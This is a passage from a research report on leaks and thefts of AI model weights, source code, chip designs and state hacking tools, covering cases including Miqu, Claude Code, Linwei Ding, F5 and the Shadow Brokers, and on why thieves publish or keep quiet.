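Two other models seem to have leaked when their developers were about to publish them anyway. In June 2023 Stability AI offered SDXL 0.9, a new image model, to researchers who applied for it, and planned to release the finished version openly in mid-July. According to a log kept by the model-sharing site Civitai (2023), the early version leaked to torrent sites while testers and selected creators had access. Civitai noted on 9 July that Stability AI had quietly let everyone download the model. Two days later people had to apply again, but the company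 was accepting every application. The finished version came out on 26 July, so the leak gave people access at most a few weeks early.

GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that the largest Llama 3.1 model had "allegedly" appeared on Hugging Face and then 4chan the day before its official release on 23 July 2024. If the files were genuine, the leak gave people very little advantage, because downloading such a large model over an ordinary home connection would have taken most of the extra day.

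These cases are weak evidence about models that developers intend to keep closed. A tester may feel free to share something that will be available to everyone next week, and may expect the company not to bother suing. No similar leak of important weights seems to have happened in 2025 or 2026. The known incidents of those years, such as the theft from Mistral in May 2026, mainly involved code and other data, though the Fireworks breach affected some "incomplete models".

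### Why more holders mean more risk

Suppose a company gives its weights to n people, and each independently has probability q of leaking them within a year. Each person keeps them private with probability 1 − q, so all n do with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Holders | Each leaks with probability 0.1% | Each leaks with probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
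| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The individual probabilities are invented, but the table shows why careful vetting may not be enough. With a thousand holders, a leak within the year is more likely than not even if 999 in 1,000 people can be trusted for that year. Cutting q to a tenth has about the same effect as cutting the number of holders to a tenth, but a company may find it much easier to cut the number of holders.

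The senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved. If, hypothetically, 1,000 people had the weights from the first day, each would need only a 0.07 percent chance of leaking them within six days to make the overall chance of a leak even. LLaMA's quick leak is therefore no evidence that AI researchers are generally careless.

Miqu had far fewer holders, since Mensch spoke of a few selected customers, though each customer may have let many employees use the files. Some holders can also be more likely to leak than others. One holder with a 20 percent chance of leaking adds as much risk as about 223 holders with a 0.1 percent chance each. Someone who shares weights with a handful of companies should therefore worry most about the least careful one.

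Holders do not leak independently. For example, they may all keep their copies with the same cloud company. If a break-in there is the only danger and has a 0.1 percent chance, the chance of a leak is 0.1 percent whether there are ten holders or a thousand.

Uncertainty about the holders' character also affects the chance of a leak. Suppose two cases are equally likely: either every researcher is completely reliable, or each has a 0.2 percent chance of leaking. The average is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of a leak among a thousand researchers is 43 percent instead of 63, because there is no risk in the first case.

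A larger group can make each holder more likely to leak the model. One of a thousand recipients may expect another to leak it anyway, or may think investigators will never trace a copy to them. A company that widens access also has to trust people it knows less well. In both cases q rises with n, so the table's figures for large groups are too low.

### Serving a model through an interface

A company that serves its model through a website or a programming interface (an API) sends customers the model's answers but not its weights. Customers can still misuse the answers, but they have no copy of the model to post on 4chan. Vice noted that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were already offering their newest models this way when LLaMA leaked.

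Under this arrangement, researchers can query the model but can't examine its weights or retrain it as they like. The senators asked whether Meta had considered an API or a "sandbox", a restricted system in which researchers would run the model on Meta's terms. A sandbox could allow more kinds of research than an ordinary API while keeping the weights at Meta.

An interface reduces the number of people and companies that hold a model's weights, but some employees still need access to them, and so may any cloud company that runs the model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reported in November 2026 that anyone who could access OpenAI's code could also see technical details of many of its projects. People familiar with the matter said that outsiders could have obtained sensitive information fairly easily. This suggests that OpenAI did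 not keep its secrets to a small group, though access to such details isn't the same as being able to copy a model. OpenAI said it invests heavily in security, and in August it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to its security systems.

In 2024, the policy research organisation RAND examined how to protect weights from different kinds of attackers. It concluded that if AI improved rapidly over the next few years, companies would have to start investing immediately to make their models secure enough.

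### Claude Code, March 2026

Anthropic serves its Claude models only through an interface, but it publishes programs that customers install on their own computers, such as Claude Code, which helps programmers write software. Claude Code sends requests to a Claude model over the internet, and its own code controls which tools the model can use and how. The package therefore contained no model weights, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that none leaked.

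Companies that distribute this kind of program usually compress the source code into a form that is hard to read. A separate file, called a source map, links the compressed version to the original so that the company's programmers can find bugs. Anthropic included the source map in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code by mistake. Readers could recover about 512,000 lines of code, in roughly 1,900 files, from the 59.8-megabyte source map.

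The package appeared on npm, a site where programmers share software, on 30 or 31 March; sources differ on the date. By 4:23 a.m. New York time on 31 March, Chaofan Shou, an intern at the start-up Solayer Labs, had announced the discovery on X with a download link, according to VentureBeat (2026). Copies spread on GitHub within hours, before Anthropic could delete the original, according to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*. It is unclear exactly how long the package stayed available, but people had made more than 40,000 copies by the time Anthropic removed it, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

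Anthropic's takedown effort initially went too far. On GitHub, a fork is a user's copy of a project, linked to the original. Anthropic stated that most forks of one leaked copy infringed its copyright as much as that copy did, and GitHub disabled a whole network of more than 8,100 repositories in response, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Some developers complained that they had only forked a Claude Code repository that Anthropic itself had made public. Anthropic then narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*.

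People could still find the code online afterwards, according to IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026). Developers had also started a rewritten version called Claw-Code. A company can ask a website to remove copies of its code, but it is harder to stop people from using what they learned by reading it.

Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and said the leak involved no customer data or passwords. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that the code could show attackers how Anthropic's internal systems work and help them get around its safeguards. Competitors could also learn how the company gets good results from its models. Neither group could use the code to run Claude without Anthropic's servers.

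An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025. The next month, Anthropic sent a takedown notice, apparently about that code, that covered only 15 repositories (GitHub, 2025). By 2026 the product was much more popular, and many more people were ready to copy its code. Both exposures count as accidental publication rather than theft.

### Leading closed models

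As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that the weights of any flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google have become available to download. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the companies' defences, discusses criminals obtaining such weights as a possibility. Google's Gemma models are available to download because Google chose to publish their weights. Miqu is the closest exception among the cases here, since Mistral had not published its weights, but it was an old model that the company had shared with customers.

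If someone had posted a flagship model, outsiders would probably know. Users connected Miqu with Mistral within days, and they could compare the answers from a suspected copy of Claude with those from Anthropic's own service. A leak might escape notice for a while if the files were encrypted or needed an unfamiliar program to run, but such a model would be hard to release publicly without attracting attention.

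The record doesn't show that these companies are secure. In October 2026 the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #192* that red teamers, hackers who test an organisation's defences, had got into Anthropic's internal chat system through flaws in other companies' software. He added that most of the important hacks at the time were by such testers and had done no major damage. An intruder who wanted the weights for a rival company or a government would have no reason to post them, so the lack of a public copy is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen them.

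## Google's AI chip files and other thefts by insiders

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages about the chips and data centres that Google uses to train its AI models. Meanwhile, he took a job with one Chinese start-up and then founded another. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets, and he has appealed. The LLaMA and Miqu weights became public through people who had permission to use them, but nobody is known to have published Google's files.

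### What Ding copied

Ding joined Google in May 2019. He wrote software that helped graphics processors (GPUs) run AI programs efficiently, so he was allowed to read confidential documents about the company's data centres. Google buys its GPUs from another company but also designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the files described how TPUs work, how thousands of chips communicate, and how Google's software divides the work among them. Some files concerned a network card Google had designed for its data centres.

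The prosecutors' general description of the files does not mention model weights. Anyone who obtained the files could learn how Google builds a computer for training AI, but would still have to build one and train a model on it. That knowledge was valuable to other large companies. Some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, which design their own chips, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

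Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network. Prosecutors said Ding got around this by copying text from Google's documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop. He then turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. The uploads began on 21 May 2022 and continued at intervals until 2 May 2023.

The government's count of the copied files grew as the case went on. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put it at more than 500, and the 2025 version at more than 1,000. By 2026 the government counted 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Most of these were confidential but not part of the charges. The trial concerned 105 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets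 in China Espionage Trial* (2026), or about one in twelve of those he copied.

### Whom the theft was meant to benefit

In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, Ding received emails from the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a startup that planned to make software to speed up AI programs on GPUs. The emails indicated that he had offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China and met investors for the company. Prosecutors said he never told Google.

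By the end of May 2023 Ding was running his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. He told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputers, according to Bloomberg Government. A company document he circulated that November included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's platform.

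It is less clear whether Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored programme in Shanghai that recruits people with foreign research experience. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, the trial evidence also showed that he intended to help two state-controlled entities with a supercomputer and custom chips. The jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

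Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August 2026. The prosecution had based the theft charges on the uploads, which ended in the spring of 2023, but its evidence about the Chinese government dated from September 2023 onwards. The judge wrote that this evidence "merely suggested" that Ding had by then developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He also found no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it.

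The acquittal depended partly on how prosecutors had presented the case. Ding downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was already seeking state customers. Prosecutors later argued that the download was part of the same crime, but Chhabria said they had not made that argument to the jury. Ding's lawyer told the judge that the government could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences". The ruling is therefore good evidence that Ding was not working for an intelligence service when he copied the files, but weaker evidence about what he would have done with them.

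This theft fits best under private use, although nobody has shown publicly that Ding's company, Zhisuan, built anything from Google's designs. It developed a software platform for training AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Ding might have written the platform largely from what he had learned at work, which would be hard to tell from copying.

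### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023, while he was in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google detected the upload, and on 8 December he told one of its investigators that he wanted the files as evidence of the work he had done and that he did not intend to leave the company. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all his copies. According to the indictment, he did not mention the files he had taken between May 2022 and May 2023.

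Ding then booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and resigned on 26 December. The Justice Department says he downloaded the stolen files less than two weeks before he resigned, so he apparently made a new copy after signing the statement.

On about 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. It suspended his access, searched his network activity logs and found the earlier uploads. Surveillance footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on three days in December when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this so that he would seem to be at work. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

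Google therefore discovered the main theft more than 19 months after the first upload and almost eight months after the last upload in the series. The evidence was in its own records, but the company apparently had no reason to look for it until Ding drew attention to himself. He needed money, so he had to tell potential investors in Beijing what he could do. A large company with its own engineers and data centres could have used the same files without seeking investors, so thefts by founders who need to raise money may be easier to detect than thefts for established companies.

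### The sentence, and whether anything became public

Chhabria refused in June to acquit Ding of theft or order a new trial, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay Google's losses, which the court put at nearly $190,000, and a fine. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts the fine at $2,500, but Business Today (2026) puts it at $25,000.

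The maximum sentence was ten years for each of the seven thefts. The standard range was zero to six months, but Judge Chhabria went above it because he thought it did not fully reflect the seriousness of what Ding had done, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. At the hearing, Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In his August ruling, however, he had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

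On 19 October the State Department announced sanctions on Ding's start-up, Zhisuan, and on MiraclePlus, a Chinese venture firm it accused of providing Zhisuan's first funding. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan. The indictment alleges that Ding signed an agreement giving a company affiliated with MiraclePlus 7 percent of Zhisuan in return for capital. Both could be true if the capital was never paid. Ding was already appealing his conviction when the sanctions were announced, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

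None of the charges, court reports or announcements about the case mentions any of the files appearing in public. Prosecutors would have had good reason to mention a public copy, since it would have greatly increased the harm to Google. The FBI seized Ding's devices and searched both of his accounts, but could not rule out another copy elsewhere. Three years after Google discovered the theft, the files could still be published, though much of the material will have lost value as Google replaced its chips.

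### Why a thief with a business plan keeps quiet

Ding's plan depended on few other people being able to do what he offered. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Google's designs would save a start-up and each of its competitors $20 million in development costs. The start-up would be $20 million ahead of each competitor if it kept the files to itself, but would lose that lead if it published them. In reality, publication might leave it worse off than before, because Amazon and Microsoft could do more with chip designs than a company that was still looking for investors.

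Ding's lawyers argued at trial that the documents had little value on their own, and one said that the value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent on its data centres. The jury convicted him anyway, but the argument helps explain why an anonymous upload would have had a small audience. Hardly anyone can manufacture a TPU, whereas thousands of people could use NovelAI's models at home.

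Publication is also riskier for an employee than for an outside hacker. Google restricted the documents to employees whose work related to them. If the documents had appeared online, investigators could have checked them against the access records and arrived at a short list of suspects. Ding's main uploads went unnoticed for as long as they did partly because nobody at Google knew anything was missing.

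These reasons apply only to insiders who want to profit from exclusive access. As far as anyone knows, the people who passed on the iBoot code, the *Star Wars Galaxies* code and Miqu were not trying to build a competing business. All three copies became public, though other people seem to have published the first two. Insiders can also sell to a middleman. According to the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), Peter Williams stole eight hacking techniques from an American defence contractor, and the case led to sanctions on a Russian broker.

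An AI company can't tell from an employee's access what they would do with stolen weights. An engineer who plans to found a competitor would probably keep them private, while a colleague with the same access who thinks the model should belong to everyone might post them the same day. Weights would also be more tempting to post than Google's chip documents, because anyone with enough hardware could use them immediately.

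### What publication does to a trade secret

American law protects a trade secret only if the owner keeps it secret, takes reasonable steps to guard it, and gains economic value from the secrecy. Publication can therefore end the protection, and a competitor may be free to use a process it finds in a public archive once the process is generally known. Courts don't necessarily treat a brief or obscure posting as the end of secrecy, so owners have a reason to get links removed quickly.

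Ding's defence relied on the same rule, arguing that much of the technology in the 105 documents was already public in Google's patents. (A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in return for publishing the invention.) It also said that Google had labelled things "Confidential" that did not deserve it, including a picture of a cartoon. The jury still found that Ding had stolen trade secrets in all seven categories that prosecutors had charged.

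Somebody in Ding's position would gain little by publishing stolen designs. The thief would still face prosecution and a claim for damages, which may be larger because the owner has lost the secret. Competitors who had no part in the theft may also gain a legal right to use the designs. For an employee who wants to hurt the company, though, the loss of legal protection is an extra reason to publish.

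Publication does not end copyright, so Microsoft, Apple and Anlatan could still demand that websites remove leaked files. But copyright covers the text of a program or document, not the ideas in it. A competitor that learned a method from a leaked design could describe it in new words or write its own code, as developers did after the Claude Code leak. Whether copyright covers model weights is also unsettled, since no person writes them. If it doesn't, AI companies depend more on trade secret law than most software companies do, and they would lose more of their legal protection in a public leak.

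### What court records miss

Google could easily have closed the Ding case without involving the police. By 8 December 2023, Ding had admitted uploading some files, given an innocent explanation and signed a statement that he had deleted them. If Google had never heard about the Beijing conference, he would probably have left the company a month later with the rest of the files, and outsiders would not know about the theft. Other companies may have similar signed statements from former employees without knowing they are false. A company that does discover a theft may still prefer a private settlement, because customers and investors would learn from a lawsuit that its security failed.

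The law on trade secrets also affects which thefts reach a criminal court. To convict Ding, prosecutors had to show that he intended to use the secrets "to the economic benefit of anyone other than the owner". That is easier to prove against an engineer with a start-up than against someone who posts files anonymously for no money. Records of trade secret prosecutions therefore probably overrepresent thefts in which the files stayed private, whereas the volunteers' list of leaked games has the opposite bias.

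Suppose insiders commit 100 thefts, half to benefit a business and half to publish the material. If prosecutors bring trade secret charges in 20 of the business cases and 5 of the others, business thefts will make up 80 percent of the court cases instead of 50. A researcher with only the court records would conclude that insiders rarely publish what they steal, even though half of them had intended to.

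Cases can also end without a conviction. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and three of its subsidiaries, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). It dropped the case "with prejudice", so it cannot bring the same charges again. Whether a count of thefts includes this case depends on whether it counts accusations or only convictions, regardless of what actually happened.

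The Ding case could also mislead a researcher about motive. Ding stood convicted of economic espionage from January to August 2026, and the Justice Department, announcing the verdict, called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. A list of thefts compiled that spring would have recorded his as committed for the benefit of the Chinese government. By autumn the recorded motive would have changed to personal enrichment, and his appeal could change it again. These changes don't affect whether the files became public, but they matter to anyone estimating how often thieves steal for a state.

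## Source code taken by foreign intelligence services

The judge in Ding's case found too little evidence that he stole for the Chinese state. In other cases, the victims have blamed foreign governments. Microsoft lost source code to Russian state hackers in 2020, and the American company F5 lost some to hackers who may have been inside its network for almost two years. There is no sign that any of this code has become public.

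### Microsoft, 2020 and 2024

In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in software from SolarWinds, whose customers included Microsoft. BeyondMachines' *Microsoft confirms hackers breached their internal systems* attributes the operation to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group it describes as sponsored by the Russian state.

Microsoft found the malicious software on its own systems and unusual activity in a small number of internal accounts. In December, Microsoft (2020) disclosed that the intruders had used one of these accounts to read source code, and said that the account had no permission to change any code. In its final report two months later, Microsoft (2021) added that the intruders had also downloaded some code, from repositories that held small parts of Azure (its cloud service), Intune (which manages companies' devices) and Exchange (its email software). Anyone who classified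 the case in January 2021 would have recorded that the intruders read the code without copying it.

The intruders could read the code for a few weeks at most, from late November 2020, when they opened the first file, until Microsoft secured the accounts in December. They may have been elsewhere in the network for longer. In nearly all the repositories, they opened only a few files, which they had found by searching. Their search terms suggested that they were looking for passwords and keys. Microsoft checked the repositories for working passwords and keys and found none. If the intruders mainly wanted a way into other systems, they had no reason to publish the code and may not have kept it.

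Microsoft played down the harm. It lets its staff read source code widely and designs its products on the assumption that attackers know the code.

The same group returned three years later with an attack on Microsoft's corporate email, which Microsoft detected on 12 January 2024. BeyondMachines, a less reliable source, says the attack began in November 2023 with a password spray, in which hackers try common passwords on many accounts. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the stolen emails to get into other systems, including some source code repositories. BeyondMachines says in its headline that the hackers stole code, but Microsoft reported only "access" to the repositories, so the case can't yet count as a theft of code.

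In March 2022, Lapsus$ published other Microsoft code, mainly for Bing and Cortana, which it had taken in a separate break-in little more than a year after the first group's theft. Unlike the first group, Lapsus$ had a Telegram channel with many followers.

### F5, 2023 to 2025

F5's BIG-IP products direct and secure internet traffic for government agencies and most of America's largest companies. According to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 15 October, the company learned on 9 August that hackers working for a state had broken in. The hackers had long-term access to the systems where F5 develops BIG-IP and where its engineers keep technical notes, and they copied parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed or finished fixing. Some of the stolen files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their systems.

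F5 did not name the state or explain in the notice how it had found the intruders. Insurance Journal's *Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (2025) cites unnamed people who blamed Chinese state-backed hackers. A Chinese official called this "groundless accusations made without evidence". People whom F5 had briefed said the hackers entered in late 2023 through F5 software that the company's own staff had left exposed to the internet, against the advice F5 gives its customers. If these people are right, the hackers were inside for about 20 months.

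The intruders in F5's network reportedly did almost nothing for more than a year. Many companies delete their activity logs after about a year because storage is expensive, so an intruder who waits long enough can outlast the record of the break-in. If F5 kept its logs for 12 months, for example, its logs in August 2025 would not have covered roughly the first eight months of the intrusion. A company in that position may know that someone was inside but be unable to list everything they took.

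A week after the disclosure, F5's security chief wrote in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that the company had not seen the stolen material in public or on the dark web, and had not seen anyone exploit the flaws described in the files. No public copy seems to have appeared in the 14 months since.

In March 2026, however, F5 learned that attackers were exploiting a BIG-IP flaw that it had first described on the day it disclosed the breach. F5 had believed the flaw could only disrupt a system, but attackers could use it to run their own programs there, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026). Beazley Security infers in *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation in F5 BIG-IP APM (CVE-2025-53521)* that the attackers "appear to have used the stolen data". This is plausible, but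 attackers can also find a flaw by comparing a program before and after a fix, and F5's fix had been available for five months. The stolen files would be a more likely explanation if the attacks began before the fix came out in October 2025, but F5 gave no starting date in its advisory.

### Google, OpenAI and other AI developers

The best-known early case is Operation Aurora. On 12 January 2010, Google announced in *A new approach to China* (2010) that in mid-December it had detected an attack from China that led to "the theft of intellectual property". Google did not specify that this meant source code. According to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A new approach to China*, Google believed that one of the main aims was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that the attackers had failed. Villeneuve (2010), in *Google's New Approach*, noted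 at the time that the Chinese government's role was unclear. About 17 years later, there is no known public copy of what the attackers took.

| Victim | Time inside | What the intruders took | From discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | Unknown | "Intellectual property" | About 4 weeks |
| Microsoft, 2020 | A few weeks in the code | Small parts of three products | Under a month |
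| Microsoft, 2023–24 | About 2 months before detection, by one account | Emails; unclear whether they copied code | 1 week for the email attack, 8 weeks for the access to code |
| F5, 2023–25 | About 20 months, by unnamed sources | Parts of BIG-IP code, details of flaws | 67 days |

None of the three thefts led to a known public release, leaving out the 2024 case, in which nobody has confirmed that code was copied. If states published half of what they stole, there would still be a 12.5 percent chance that all three thefts stayed private (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If they published a fifth, the chance would be 51 percent. The three cases are therefore some evidence that states don't usually publish stolen code, but they are too few to show whether states do so rarely or never. The evidence is a little stronger than these percentages suggest, because outsiders are more likely to hear about a theft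 if the code becomes public.

In 2023, somebody got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. The company did not announce the intrusion, and the public learned of it from press reports in 2024. There is no public evidence that a state was responsible, so the case doesn't belong in the table, but it shows that an AI company can know about an intrusion for about a year without outsiders hearing of it.

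No AI developer seems to have confirmed in 2025 or 2026 that a foreign intelligence service stole its model weights. Jacob Coxon gave no proof for his claim about Chinese spies, and the American agencies' accusations against Chinese companies were about distillation.

### What a state gains by keeping quiet

A state that steals source code can use it to spy on the owner's customers. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, links Brickstorm, the malware reportedly found at F5, to a group that steals code from technology providers and searches it for flaws. The group uses those flaws to break into the systems of the providers' customers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). One theft from a company like F5 could therefore help the group break into thousands of other organisations.

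The hackers can exploit flaws in the stolen code only while those flaws remain unfixed. If they published the code, F5 and independent researchers would search it too, and each fix would leave the hackers with one fewer flaw to use. Fixes can come quickly. On the day F5 disclosed the theft, it released fixes for serious flaws described in the stolen files, and the new versions were downloaded 24,000 times within about a week.

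The hackers also want the victim to leave its defences unchanged. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Lurked Nearly 400 Days in Networks With Stealthy BrickStorm Malware* describes intruders in the same campaign who stayed in networks for more than a year. Someone who stays that long can copy new code as the company writes it. After F5 discovered its intruders, it improved its monitoring, changed how it managed updates and brought in outside security companies. If the hackers had published the code earlier, F5 would have made the same changes sooner and the hackers would have lost their access.

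Publication would also give the code to rival intelligence services and criminals, who could use it against any companies and agencies in the thief's own country that run the same products. A public copy might help investigators identify who broke into the network, which would make the theft harder to deny.

Some of these reasons apply less to model weights. Stolen weights keep working after the victim discovers the theft, so a state would lose less from discovery. It would still have reason to protect its access, because a stolen model soon loses its lead and a spy who can also steal the next one is worth more than any single copy. Publishing the first model would put that access at risk. It would also give the model to the state's rivals while it was still ahead.

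A state might pass stolen weights to a domestic company, which would still be private use. But the company could then train the model further and release the result as its own, giving the public a model derived from the stolen one without anyone announcing a leak. There is no confirmed case of this, and the owner of the original might recognise the derived model.

### Services that steal in order to publish

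Some intelligence services publish what they steal. The best-known example is the release of Democratic Party emails during the 2016 US election campaign, which the United States attributed to Russian military intelligence. Such releases have mostly contained correspondence, which can embarrass a politician within hours and which, unlike source code, most voters can understand without technical knowledge.

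A state that wanted to hurt an AI company could probably do more damage by publishing employees' messages than by publishing source code. Model weights might be different, because a country that had fallen far behind could publish a rival's best model to destroy the rival's commercial lead, even though other countries would benefit too. No state is known to have done this, and a state that could use the model would lose much of the advantage of having it by making it public.

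### Thefts that nobody finds or reports

All of these cases are known because the victim found the intruder and disclosed it, in some cases because the law required it. Publicly traded American companies must tell investors about cyberattacks that matter to their business, which is why F5 filed its notice. Microsoft reported the access to its repositories in a similar filing, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2024). But the Justice Department can allow a delay, as it did for F5 in September 2025, and a company that considers an attack unimportant to investors may not have to file at all. OpenAI was privately owned in 2023, so it did not have to file.

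Google said in 2010 that the same attackers had targeted at least twenty other large companies. Suppose all twenty lost code and only Google disclosed its loss. A list based on public statements would then contain one theft out of 21, or about 5 percent. Security companies often know of victims that the public has never heard of. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reported that Mandiant had been responding to intrusions with the BRICKSTORM malware since March 2025, notably at law firms and companies that provide software online.

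Intruders who leave quickly are probably the least likely to appear in any list. If a company had a 5 percent chance each month of noticing an intruder (an invented figure), it would catch about 64 percent of intruders who stayed for 20 months but only about 10 percent of those who left after two. The F5 hackers may therefore have stayed longer than usual. An intelligence service that copied a model's weights in one weekend and never returned would have a much better chance of keeping the theft secret, provided nobody noticed the transfer.

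## Stolen state hacking tools

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Within eleven weeks, other hackers had used them in two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record. Before the release, two groups that security companies link to China already had versions of some of these tools but had not disclosed them.

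Many of the tools were exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in software. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Once the maker releases a fix, the exploit works only on computers without the fix.

### The Shadow Brokers, 2016 to 2017

In mid-August 2016 the Shadow Brokers invited the public to bid for the "cyber weapons" of the Equation Group, security researchers' name for a very skilled group of hackers that most experts believe to be part of the NSA. They gave away some files as samples and put others in a locked archive that anyone could download, promising the key to the highest bidder. Fortune (2016) reported that their announcement was in poor English and ended with a rant against "wealthy elites".

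The sellers wanted a million bitcoins, then worth more than half a billion dollars, and failed to get them, according to Malwarebytes' *ShadowBrokers fails to collect 1M bitcoins* (2017). A buyer had little reason to pay so much, because software makers knew from the auction that somebody had the tools, and the buyer could not know who else had a copy. WikiLeaks, which publishes secret documents, said within days that it had obtained the archive and would release its own "pristine copy", but it does not seem to have done so.

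On 8 January 2017 the Shadow Brokers published a list of the folders in their collection. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a study by the security company Check Point, reports that the list clearly showed the group had the NSA's main attack software for Windows. On 8 April the group gave away the password to a locked archive of tools for Linux and similar systems. Six days later it released the Windows tools, also for free, according to the Norwegian security company mnemonic.

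Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the files. Many people guessed in 2016 that the thief had found them on an outside server the NSA used for operations. That would fit a September 2016 Reuters report that investigators were examining an operative's "mistake" (listed in CCDCOE's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*).

In *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2017) repeated his guess about the motive for the release. He reasoned that somebody had stolen the files in 2013, kept them secret for three years and then wanted the world to know. He thought only a few governments might do that, and he would have bet on Russia. He saw the release as a warning to the Obama administration not to punish Russia for hacking the Democratic Party. He offered no proof, but if he was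 right, a state kept stolen tools secret for years and published them when threatening another government became more useful than keeping them for its own use.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

The WannaCry ransomware began to spread on 12 May 2017, four weeks after the release of the Windows tools. It copied itself from one computer to the next with EternalBlue, one of the NSA's exploits, and disrupted hospitals in Britain and companies around the world. NotPetya followed on 27 June, starting in Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, but its victims had no real way to recover their files.

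Estimates of the damage vary widely. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from each attack at billions of dollars, while Itkin and Cohen put WannaCry's at hundreds of millions. Neither explains the figure. The best-known number for NotPetya, about $10 billion, is a White House estimate. Companies rarely publish their losses from an attack, and including lost sales as well as repairs can make an estimate several times larger.

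The leak can't be blamed for all of this damage. NotPetya also spread using passwords it found on infected computers, so it could reach machines that were safe from the NSA's exploits. It might have caused much of the same harm without those exploits. WannaCry depended more heavily on EternalBlue, so there is a stronger case that the leak caused its damage.

The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. Publication therefore helped governments that already employed capable hackers, as well as criminals who could never have stolen the tools from the NSA themselves. But if Schneier was right about Russia, its government already had the tools and did not need the public copy.

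Microsoft fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers released the tool. It had cancelled February's monthly fixes and combined them with March's. The timing suggests that somebody, most likely the NSA, had warned the company after the Shadow Brokers published their list of folders. WannaCry's victims had 59 days to install the fix before the attack, unless they used a version of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. After the attack began, Microsoft also released a fix for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting three years earlier.

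### The same tools in private hands

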